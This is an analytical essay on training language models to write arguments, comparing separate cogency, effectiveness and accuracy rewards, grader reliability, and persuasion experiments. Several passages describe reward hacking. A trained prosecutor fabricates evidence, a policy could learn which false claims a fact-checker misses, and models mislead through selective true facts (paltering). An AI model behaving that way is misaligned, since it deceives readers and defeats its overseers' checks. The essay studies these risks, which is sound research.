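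Knowing the right conclusion may not help with the usual task in argument generation, where the prompt assigns a side. Suppose the council lowers the limit, collisions fall sharply, and everyone accepts that the decision was right. The argument from accident figures and the argument about Anna both supported it, so a reward for reaching the right conclusion would be the same for both. The policy would learn as little from them as from a group in which every argument fails a hard gate.

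This problem is partly hidden in mathematics, where a question can have many possible answers and bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one by luck. In a dispute with only two sides, bad reasoning has a good chance of supporting the right one. Even in mathematics, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that flawed reasoning can produce a correct final answer. The judge in that experiment had to decide whether the answer was correct, so a critic who found a real gap in the reasoning was still supposed to lose if the answer was right.

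A debate can be held without an answer key because it needs only a judge. But the DeepMind researchers warn that when there is no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. In Carro and colleagues' study, the judge mostly favoured the same side whoever argued for it, which suggests that a debate about values may largely reward agreement with the judge.

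One way to adapt debate to argument generation would be to let the critic win by identifying a false premise or a step that does not follow, rather than by showing that the conclusion is wrong. The critic could then beat the argument about Anna by quoting the line about drivers not caring who they kill, even if the judge supports a lower limit. None of these experiments used that rule. It would reward soundness more directly than a verdict on the conclusion, but the judge would again have to recognise real gaps in reasoning when the critic pointed to them, and reject unfounded objections.

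## Whether graders can tell cogency from effectiveness

A weighted sum or a gate helps only if the cogency score adds information that the effectiveness score lacks. Most of the evidence comes from human-written arguments, because several graders have marked the same texts.

### Human graders

The Dagstuhl-15512 corpus of Wachsmuth and colleagues holds 320 texts from online debates on 16 issues. Three experts, all of whom had helped write the taxonomy, scored the 304 argumentative texts from 1 to 3 on every dimension. In an earlier trial, seven graders had agreed little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After the researchers rewrote the guidelines, the two experts who agreed most reached 0.44 for cogency and 0.45 for effectiveness.

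Yet each expert's cogency marks closely followed that expert's own effectiveness marks, with an average correlation of 0.81. Alpha and correlation are different measures, but the large gap between 0.44 and 0.81 suggests that an expert's cogency mark predicted the same expert's effectiveness mark better than it predicted a colleague's cogency mark.

The effectiveness marks also followed the reasoning more closely than the rhetoric. They had a correlation of 0.73 with local sufficiency, compared with 0.31 (emotional appeal) to 0.54 (arrangement) for the five sub-dimensions of effectiveness. Perhaps good reasoning did the most to persuade these experts, or perhaps they judged persuasiveness by how well reasoned a text was. Neither would make them good at predicting how many readers the argument about Anna will persuade.

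*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger corpus, GAQCorpus, of 5,285 debate posts, question-forum answers and restaurant reviews. Graders gave each text four marks instead of 15, one for each main dimension and one for overall quality, and used the sub-dimensions as questions to keep in mind. Trained linguists graded some texts, groups of ten crowd workers graded others, and both graded 1,138. Agreement varied greatly with the type of text.

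| Agreement (alpha) | Cogency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl-15512, two most agreeing experts | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GAQCorpus, experts with each other in trials: debates | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| The same: question forum | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| The same: reviews | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| GAQCorpus, experts' average with crowd's average: debates | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| The same: question forum | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| The same: reviews | 0.32 | 0.32 |

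For debates, the crowd's average scores on the different dimensions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 with one another. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* reports lower correlations for the experts and concludes that they were more discerning. They may have been, but the crowd's scores average ten people's ratings and the experts' average at most three. Averaging more ratings reduces random error, which raises correlations even if both groups are equally discerning.

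Three experts disagreed about how one text's cogency compared with its effectiveness. The text defends censorship so clumsily that its author may be joking. On a scale of 1 to 5, the first expert gave it 4 for cogency and 1 for effectiveness, the second gave it 4 and 5, and the third gave it 2 for both.

Some evidence suggests that the two sets of marks are not interchangeable. Lauscher and colleagues trained a model on IBM-Rank-30k, a dataset whose raters had said only whether they would recommend an argument to a friend. On GAQCorpus debates, the model's predictions correlated at 0.38 with the effectiveness marks and 0.27 with the cogency marks, and the correlation with effectiveness was also higher for the other two types of text. However, a model trained on the separate GAQCorpus marks predicted the IBM ratings about equally well with its cogency score (0.311) and its effectiveness score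 (0.313). This model may have learned much the same score for both qualities, even though their labels differed.

### Language models as graders

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on 1,271 arguments about 20 topics. The models compared 13,952 pairs separately on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into rankings. The rankings from the best performer, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters given three worked examples per topic, correlated with crowd workers' rankings at 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic.

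The model's rankings agree moderately with the crowd's, and by almost the same amount on all three dimensions. Those figures could come from a model that distinguished the dimensions equally well, or from one that ranked everything by one general impression, if the crowd had done the same. The correlations between the model's three rankings would help show which explanation is right. Only one worker judged each pair, so the noise in the human rankings is also unknown. Telling the model to think through the sub-dimensions made little difference. The average correlation was 0.465, compared with 0.442 for a plain instruction and 0.473 with examples.

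These are comparisons with a crowd. The closest result for experts comes from the larger judge tested for the moral-argument tournament. It agreed with the Dagstuhl experts about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a modest standard because their alpha is around 0.45.

Weak judges may fail to measure one dimension at all. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 language models grade essays from the Thai bar exam, under a rubric that covers both the final answer and the reasoning. One weak model gave high marks whenever the answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another based its marks on whether the reasoning cited the decisive law, even if the answer was right. Developers often choose small judges because training needs so many verdicts, and they risk this kind of failure.

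### Two explanations for the high correlation

Good writers tend to be both cogent and effective. Someone who has looked up accident figures for an argument has probably also taken care over the order of the paragraphs. Good reasons also persuade people. If this explains the correlation between cogency and effectiveness scores, graders are reporting a real pattern in human writing.

Graders may instead show the halo effect, in which their overall impression of an argument influences every mark they give it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) dates the study of this effect in human raters to 1920 and cites more recent work on related effects in language models.

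The Dagstuhl figures suggest a halo effect, because each expert's scores agreed more across dimensions than the experts agreed with one another. But the experts weren't necessarily careless. An expert who rejects a premise on political grounds may honestly find the argument both less cogent and less persuasive than a colleague does.

One way to separate the explanations is to correlate one grader's cogency marks with a different grader's effectiveness marks, so that no single grader's impression of an argument can affect both. Suppose two graders' marks correlate at 0.45 on each dimension. If cogency and effectiveness were one quality, one grader's cogency marks should also correlate with the other's effectiveness marks at about 0.45. If the two qualities were unrelated, that correlation should be near zero, even if each grader's own two sets of marks correlated at 0.81. The test needs every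 grader's individual marks, and published corpora sometimes give only averages. A later project described in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* would be a good basis for the test, since it had 108 undergraduates re-grade the Dagstuhl texts, with up to ten graders per argument.

That test would miss an impression that all graders share. In GAQCorpus debates, text length alone correlated at 0.44 with cogency scores and 0.40 with effectiveness scores. Longer texts may contain better arguments, or graders may be giving credit for length. To find out, researchers could edit one quality at a time. They could rewrite the argument from accident figures in dull prose with every premise intact, then restore the original prose and remove the premise about survival at lower speeds. A grader who can tell the dimensions apart should lower mainly the effectiveness score for the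 dull version. For the version with the missing premise, the grader should lower the cogency score, and lower the effectiveness score only as far as readers care about the missing reason.

### How much of the gap is noise

Even a grader without a halo effect has trouble identifying arguments that are high on one dimension and low on the other. Every score contains some error, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of what the scores have in common but keeps the errors of both.

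The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between arguments. Write r₁₁ for the reliability of the cogency score, r₂₂ for that of the effectiveness score and r₁₂ for the correlation between them. If both scores have the same spread and their errors are unrelated, then

reliability of the gap = ((r₁₁ + r₂₂)/2 − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂).

Suppose both scores have a reliability of 0.85, which is higher than most of the agreement figures above suggest, and correlate at 0.8. The formula then gives the gap between them a reliability of 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. If each score has a variance of 1, the variance of the gap is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each score contributes 0.15 of error, so 0.3 of that 0.4 is noise.

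| Correlation between the scores | Each score's reliability 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If an argument like the one about Anna scores one standard deviation higher on effectiveness than on cogency, and the reliability is 0.25, the best estimate of the real gap is a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors and the real differences are normally distributed, about 18% of arguments with that measured gap have no real gap or one in the opposite direction. Separate scores are supposed to catch arguments with gaps like this, but a developer who listed the "persuasive but weak" ones would include many because of grading errors.

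A gate is less affected by grading error because it uses the cogency score directly instead of subtracting one score from the other. Over all arguments, the cogency score has a reliability of 0.85. Among arguments with the same effectiveness score, its reliability falls to 0.58, because their true cogency varies much less while the grading error stays the same. The gate would still catch some weak but persuasive arguments, though with many more mistakes than one would expect from a reliability of 0.85.

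The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is false for the Dagstuhl figures. With alpha as a rough substitute for reliability, it gives about −1.9, which is impossible for a share of variance. Whatever made one expert differ from another on cogency also moved that expert's effectiveness mark. An error that raises both scores equally cancels out of the gap, so the experts' gaps may be more reliable than the formula suggests. Measuring how much more reliable would require the experts' individual marks.

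Repeating the same call to a language model can make its grading look more reliable than it is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays several times each. Averaging two calls was enough to make a model's scores reproducible (at least 0.80), but repetition did not make them as accurate as a human grader's. A model's scores can be reproducible even if it consistently mistakes a touching story for evidence.

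### Why the correlation may not survive training

A correlation of 0.8 describes the particular set of texts it was measured on. In human writing, if an argument is two standard deviations above average in effectiveness, its expected cogency is 1.6 standard deviations above average. A policy rewarded for effectiveness can depart from that pattern, because any change that moves readers earns reward, including changes that few human writers would make. If the policy raised effectiveness by two standard deviations only by adding sad anecdotes, cogency might not rise at all. A similar relation did shift in the tournament of moral arguments, where the dimension closest to the judge's overall verdict was rhetoric for human-written texts but dialectic for the policy's.

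This could help the case for separate scores. If actual cogency and effectiveness diverge and the correlation between their scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the table shows the reliability of the gap rising from 0.25 to 0.70. But a grader with a strong halo effect would score the anecdotes as cogent too, and the measured correlation would stay at 0.8 while the reasoning got worse. A steady correlation during training is therefore reassuring only if someone has already tested the grader on edited arguments.

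Training also compares arguments that resemble one another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, compared ten leading models and found that real differences between them made up only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of questions. Eight arguments from one policy may be similarly hard to rank. If their real variance were half that of human-written arguments and the error stayed the same, a reliability of 0.85 would drop to about 0.74.

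### Better ways to ask

Supporters of separate rewards can accept all this and argue that the questions were too broad. Graders can answer "How cogent is this?" from an overall impression, but liking or disliking the text is less likely to decide their answer to "Does the text draw a conclusion about all drivers from one driver?" In the Dagstuhl corpus, the correlation between two narrower dimensions, local sufficiency and emotional appeal, was only 0.25. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because noise and a lack of variation both lower correlations. The experts agreed on emotional appeal less than on almost any other dimension, and 235 of the 304 texts received the middle mark for it.

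Asking about each dimension separately has more direct support. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left among a grader's sub-scores after accounting for the quality of the essay and the grader's severity. In an exploratory test on school essays, scoring each trait in a separate call roughly halved the halo, but those traits are not the same as cogency and effectiveness. It also isn't clear that language models show more halo than people. A first comparison suggested that their halo was at least as strong as trained human graders', but a check on the same essays found no credible excess.

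A developer can use a different grader for each dimension, so that one grader's overall impression doesn't affect both scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that, after correcting for how judges used the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Two versions of one model are therefore unlikely to make independent errors. Even graders from different families can share a bias toward long or fluent arguments.

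Some graders also score more strictly than others. In Sunkavalli's study, two models that agreed equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and a new version of a model shifted its scores by as much as 133 points. An argument might then seem more effective than cogent only because the effectiveness grader scores more leniently, and a gate at 0.5 would be strict or lenient depending on the grading model. Calibrating each grader on a human-scored sample removes most of this offset. In Sunkavalli's worst case, it cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a threshold from 56% to 10%.

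The most thorough change would be to measure effectiveness directly instead of asking graders to rate it. Readers would state how far they agree with a claim, read the argument, and then state their agreement again. This is closer to the definition of effectiveness, and it doesn't require anyone to guess what will persuade other people. Legal experts found this hard in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). Two experts chose which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, and the language models acting as judges were also most persuaded by them. But those models were consistently least persuaded by GPT-4o's arguments, which neither expert ranked last.

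Change of belief is also hard to measure reliably, because it too is a difference between two correlated answers, given before and after reading. One reader's shift from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale may only reflect inconsistency, so each argument needs many readers, who should resemble the intended audience. That is expensive when a policy writes thousands of arguments. Language models can stand in for readers, as they did in ToMAP, but then the scores measure what persuades those models. A developer would also still need a grader for cogency. Because sound reasons change some people's minds, the two measures should remain somewhat correlated even when neither grader sees the other's score.

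## Whether persuasive effect comes at the cost of accuracy

Accuracy should be easier than cogency to score separately, because a fact-checker can look up a claim without judging the argument around it. Whether developers need a separate accuracy score depends on what happens to accuracy when they reward persuasion alone. One score would be enough if the more persuasive argument were always at least as accurate. If every gain in persuasiveness came from false statements, requiring accuracy would remove most of what makes the arguments persuasive. The experiments so far fall between these extremes, and how much persuasiveness is lost by requiring accuracy seems to depend on how much true evidence supports the conclusion.

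### Accuracy as persuasion rises

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. They involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people who had the conversation and a control group who did not.

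GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from what the models wrote, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

One of the experiments tested a reward for persuasion. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. With two open Llama models, this added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

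That loss is small, but the method optimised only mildly, because the reward model selected among replies without changing the model that wrote them. Picking the best of 12 can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour much more. For example, the prosecutor that Wei and colleagues trained only to sway a sceptical juror learned to fabricate much more evidence.

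The prompt also affected accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on the participant's moral values, or on drawing out the participant's own views, were less persuasive than the second prompt. But in the most persuasive models, the facts-and-evidence prompt also produced the least accurate claims.

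| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies, open Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Information prompt instead of others, GPT-4o from March 2025 | Higher | 78% to 62% |
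| Information prompt instead of others, GPT-4.5, second experiment | Higher | 70% to 56% |
| Information prompt instead of others, GPT-4.5, third experiment | Higher | 82% to 72% |

Among open models fine-tuned in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, perhaps because more capable models can produce more true claims. Gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy when researchers or developers pushed a given model to persuade harder. For the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points and 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16.0% for the average conversation.

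### False claims or more claims

These results have two possible explanations. False claims may be especially persuasive, because a model that is free to invent evidence can choose whatever figure helps its argument most. Alternatively, making many claims may be persuasive, and a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. An accuracy reward has to reduce effectiveness if the first explanation is right, but under the second the reduction can be small as long as the model can find enough true claims to make.

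The most persuasive conversations contained more claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Assuming exactly 25 and 10, accurate claims rose from about 8 to between 15 and 16, and inaccurate ones from about 2 to between 9 and 10. About half of the 15 extra claims were therefore inaccurate, compared with 22% of the 10 made with the other prompts.

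A larger number of claims can't by itself explain the drop in accuracy, because more claims at the same error rate would leave the share of accurate ones unchanged. The extra claims must also have been less accurate. This is plausible, since a model that has already used the best-known facts about speed limits has to turn to ones it knows less well, or invent some.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of falsehood by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. Estimated persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They concluded that the errors were more likely a by-product of persuasion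 than a cause of it.

The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction hardly changed how much the model fabricated. The number of claims also explains only part of the gain of 2.32 points from the persuasion reward model. That reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points. It seems to have selected for something else in the replies as well, which the published analysis doesn't identify.

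*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a June preprint, also measured accuracy. It compared language models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models were more persuasive than every group of people. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

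Across 13 human and AI conditions, the total number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

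These figures suggest that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. If so, an accuracy reward would reduce effectiveness only where no true claim could replace the false one. The evidence can't establish this, because it consists of correlations between conditions that differed in many ways.

The researchers also reduced the number of claims experimentally, by limiting a model to the debaters' message length and writing speed. This cut its claims per conversation from 37 to about 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI. Shorter and slower messages could have weakened the effect in other ways too, although participants' ratings of argument strength and how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of how understood they felt.

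Another experiment suggests that a model can drop many of its claims without losing much persuasive effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk to Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their first study had 1,290 participants in eight conditions, three of which bear on the role of claims.

| Instruction to the model | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
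|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Do the same as briefly as possible | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning eliminated most of the effect. The brief version made about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2) but showed no sign of being less persuasive. If each claim added 0.30 points, the brief version should have lost about 2.6 points. After adjusting for initial belief, the reported 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, so a loss that large is unlikely.

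The figure of 0.30 comes from political issues, on which models usually made far fewer claims, and the first few relevant facts may produce most of the persuasive effect. If so, a policy that already makes 25 claims could omit the ten to which it assigns the lowest confidence without becoming much less persuasive. The researchers did not test this directly, because they instructed the models to be brief rather than to drop doubtful claims.

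### Restricting a persuader to accurate statements

The most direct evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. In each of four experiments, they randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

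The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The researchers removed its safeguards for the first experiment and used the standard version for the other two. In the first two, they allowed the model to invent evidence in its prompt instructions. In the third, they withdrew that permission and instructed the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They then had a model with web search check the claims that supported the assigned side, and counted as false any that scored below 40 out of 100.

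| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting | Rise in belief | False claims when debunking | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 11.8% | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| Standard, accurate statements only | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 4.0% | 11.0 points |

The restriction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two thirds. Debunking was slightly less effective than before, but the difference could be due to chance. 91% of the theories were false according to the same fact-checking method. The restriction therefore weakened the model's arguments most when they supported a false conclusion, which is what a developer would want.

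Part of the loss came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, it rose by about 7.6 points, which is 64% of the standard version's effect. Roughly, then, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven points lost and changing sides for about three. This split is uncertain because the model may have tried mainly when the theory had some true evidence in its favour.

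The comparison is also limited because the researchers randomised which side the model argued for, but not whether it was restricted to accurate statements. The effect of that restriction has to be judged across separate experiments, and participants in the third were on average about 11 years younger than those in the first two. The third experiment was also not preregistered separately, so the researchers describe all its results as exploratory, although they chose the new prompt before collecting the data and kept the rest of the second experiment's procedure.

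The fourth experiment tested newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82.1% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. The model with the fewest false claims had the largest effect, which fits the idea that falsehood doesn't persuade better than truth, though three models are too few to be strong evidence. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

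Readers' ratings of the arguments were not a reliable measure of accuracy. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 out of 5, although the former contained more than twice the share of false claims. A cogency score based on those ratings would have rewarded the less accurate side. The pattern was similar in the second experiment. However, an analysis of all four experiments that combined several ratings of the model found an advantage for debunking, so the preference for conspiracy arguments may not be general.

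None of these experiments restricted a model to accurate statements in a dispute over policy, such as the speed limit on Mill Road. Both sides in such disputes usually have some true evidence, so the restriction might make either only slightly less persuasive. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can also be large, since penalising misconduct greatly reduced their trained prosecutor's gain in persuasion. But the penalty also covered misconduct other than false statements, and the prosecutor couldn't look beyond its fixed list of evidence for a true claim to replace one it had invented.

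Prompting GPT-4o to be truthful also differs from training a policy with a reward. GPT-4o followed the instruction without being trained against a fact-checker, but a policy rewarded for both persuasion and a fact-checker's verdict could learn which false claims the checker tends to miss. If accuracy were scored as the share of claims that are accurate, the policy could also raise its score by making fewer checkable claims. The effectiveness reward would discourage it from leaving out evidence altogether, because arguments without evidence did so badly in *Just the Facts*.

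### Selective use of true facts

GPT-4o persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories even when restricted to accurate statements. Among the conversations in which it promoted a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this tactic paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims together to imply a false conclusion.

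Suppose researchers have done ten equally good studies of streets like Mill Road. Three found fewer collisions after the speed limit was lowered, and seven found no change. An argument for the lower limit describes the three favourable studies correctly and doesn't mention the others. Every checkable statement in it is true, so it gets full marks for accuracy, but it misrepresents the evidence.

A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose lower limits either work on such streets or don't, and a reader initially thinks both equally likely. Each study has a 60% chance of finding fewer collisions if the limits work, and a 30% chance of finding fewer by luck if they don't. Each favourable study then doubles the odds that the limits work, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

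| What the reader knows | Odds that lower limits work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable studies and nothing about any others | 2³ = 8 | 89% |
| All ten results | 2³ × (0.4/0.7)⁷ ≈ 0.16 | 14% |
| Ten studies exist, and the author would cite three favourable ones if there were at least three | 0.988/0.617 ≈ 1.6 | 62% |

The last row describes a sceptical reader who knows how the author chose the evidence but not what the other seven studies found. The chance that at least three of the ten studies are favourable is 98.8% if the limits work and 61.7% if they don't, so finding three to cite is only weak evidence that they work. A reader who took the argument at face value would be 89% confident in a conclusion that the full evidence makes unlikely.

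An argument that cites three favourable studies and omits seven that point the other way should score poorly on local sufficiency, which is part of cogency. Its premises are acceptable and relevant, but they are not enough to support the conclusion when most of the results contradict it. The omission also counts against global sufficiency, because the argument fails to rebut an obvious objection, but global sufficiency is part of reasonableness and would not affect a cogency score.

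A sufficiency grader can easily miss the omission, because someone who reads only the argument sees three studies that agree and has fair reason to accept the conclusion. An accuracy checker who looks up each cited study will confirm that it exists and found what the argument claims. To notice the omission, the grader has to look for studies the argument does not cite, or have a list of all ten.

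If the argument said "research shows that lower limits prevent collisions on streets like this", an accuracy checker could reject it as a false summary of the ten studies. A model could avoid the penalty by writing "three studies found fewer collisions" and leaving the reader to generalise.

A grader also cannot simply require every argument to cite all the evidence. Suppose seven unfavourable studies each lasted only a month, while three favourable ones followed streets for five years. An author could have good reason to rely on the three. To decide whether that reason justified leaving out the other seven, the grader would have to assess the author's reasoning as well as check individual facts.

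## Whether a separate soundness signal produces sounder arguments

An imperfect grader could still teach a policy to reason better. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same topics, one with a single overall score and the other with separate scores. Experts would then check the soundness of arguments that readers found equally persuasive, without knowing which copy wrote them. The arguments must be equally persuasive because a policy can become sounder just by arguing more cautiously, and a developer could get the same result from a single score by stopping training early.

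None of the studies discussed here made that comparison. In the tournament of moral arguments, for example, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded only the overall verdict. Wei and colleagues penalised their prosecutor separately for misconduct, but the version without the penalty also had a plainer prompt and was more persuasive. The remaining evidence comes from a model trained on labelled fallacies, a model rewarded for grounded reasoning, and a system that revises its drafts without any training.

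### Training on labelled fallacies

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models write fallacious arguments because they don't understand fallacies. They took 1,968 short arguments from a dataset called ExplaGraphs, assumed they were sound, and had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each, which made 7,872 pairs. They gave ChatGPT definitions and examples of 13 types of fallacy, and the mix of types roughly matched that of an existing collection. The most common type was faulty generalisation, at 18%. One of ChatGPT's fallacious arguments was that because one cannabis smoker became successful, all of them will.

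Two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Mistral, first learned to imitate the sound arguments. The researchers then trained them with a method they call fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), which minimises the sum of two losses. (A loss is a number that training pushes down.) For a sound argument s and a fallacious argument f of type k,

preference loss = −log σ(β × [log π(s) − log π(f)]) − log π(s),

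classification loss = −w₀ × log P(no fallacy | s) − wₖ × log P(type k | f),

total loss = preference loss + 0.3 × classification loss.

Here π is the probability the policy gives to an argument, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The preference loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to write the sound argument and less likely to write the fallacious one. The classification loss falls as a small classifier attached to the policy gets better at identifying the type of fallacy. The weight wₖ is the share of the training fallacies that belong to type k, and w₀ is the smallest of those shares. Common fallacies therefore contribute more to the loss, both because they appear more often and because each instance carries more weight. A type three times as common as another contributes about nine times as much if the classifier is equally bad at both.

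The classifier learns from the fixed set of pairs and never scores an argument that the policy has generated, so this separate signal isn't a reward in the usual sense. But the classifier takes the policy's internal state as input, so training it to recognise fallacies also changes the weights that the policy uses to generate arguments.

One comparison method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is closer to a separate soundness reward. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its whole reward here was a fallacy classifier's score of the policy's own arguments. The researchers also tried three methods that learn directly from the sound and fallacious arguments: direct preference optimisation (DPO), contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). FIPO is CPO with the classification loss added.

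GPT-4 then labelled each model's arguments on 400 test topics from ExplaGraphs. For Llama-2, it also labelled arguments on 100 topics from Debatepedia.

| Training | Llama-2, fallacious | Mistral, fallacious | Llama-2 on new topics, fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.5% | 32.5% | 58% |
| DPO | 31% | 33.75% | 61% |
| CPO | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| PPO with a fallacy classifier as reward | 26% | 29% | 52% |
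| KTO | 27.75% | 27.75% | 44% |
| FIPO | 17% | 19.5% | 45% |

On topics from the same source as the training data, FIPO roughly halved the fallacy rate for Llama-2 and cut it by 40% for Mistral. On new topics, the fall from 58% to 45% is less certain. If we treat the two sets of 100 arguments as independent, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of about one point. KTO did as well without any classification loss. But FIPO, which adds that loss to CPO, did much better than CPO alone on the new topics, so the loss does seem to have helped CPO.

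How much that helped depended on the weights. With an unweighted classification loss, Llama-2's fallacy rate was 29%, no better than the 28% it reached with CPO alone. The multiplier also mattered. Compared with the 0.3 setting, 0.6 reduced fallacies further but lowered overall quality as judged by GPT-4 or human raters, while 0.1 hardly reduced fallacies at all. A weighted sum of rewards involves the same kind of trade-off as this weighted sum of losses.

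Prompting reduced fallacies nearly as much as training did. The researchers gave the original models a definition of a logical fallacy and two examples, and told them not to commit one. On 100 topics, this reduced the fallacy rate from 55% to 21% for Llama-2 and from 38% to 18% for Mistral. Those topics were not the full test set, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with FIPO's. The researchers reasonably wanted models that reason well without such help, but a developer who only wants fewer fallacies might get most of the benefit from the prompt.

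### Fewer generalisations, more appeals to emotion

The totals hide a difference between the two sets of topics. These are the counts for Llama-2.

| GPT-4's label | 400 ExplaGraphs topics, before FIPO | After | 100 new topics, before FIPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 110 | 28 | 17 | 18 |
| Fallacy of relevance | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Appeal to emotion | 4 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
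| All others | 22 | 30 | 22 | 15 |

On the ExplaGraphs topics, the whole improvement came from fewer faulty generalisations, the fallacy with the largest weight. All other fallacies together rose from 28 to 40. On new topics, faulty generalisation did not fall, and most of the improvement came from arguments staying relevant. The model may have learned to avoid the kind of generalisation common in ExplaGraphs rather than how much evidence a generalisation needs.

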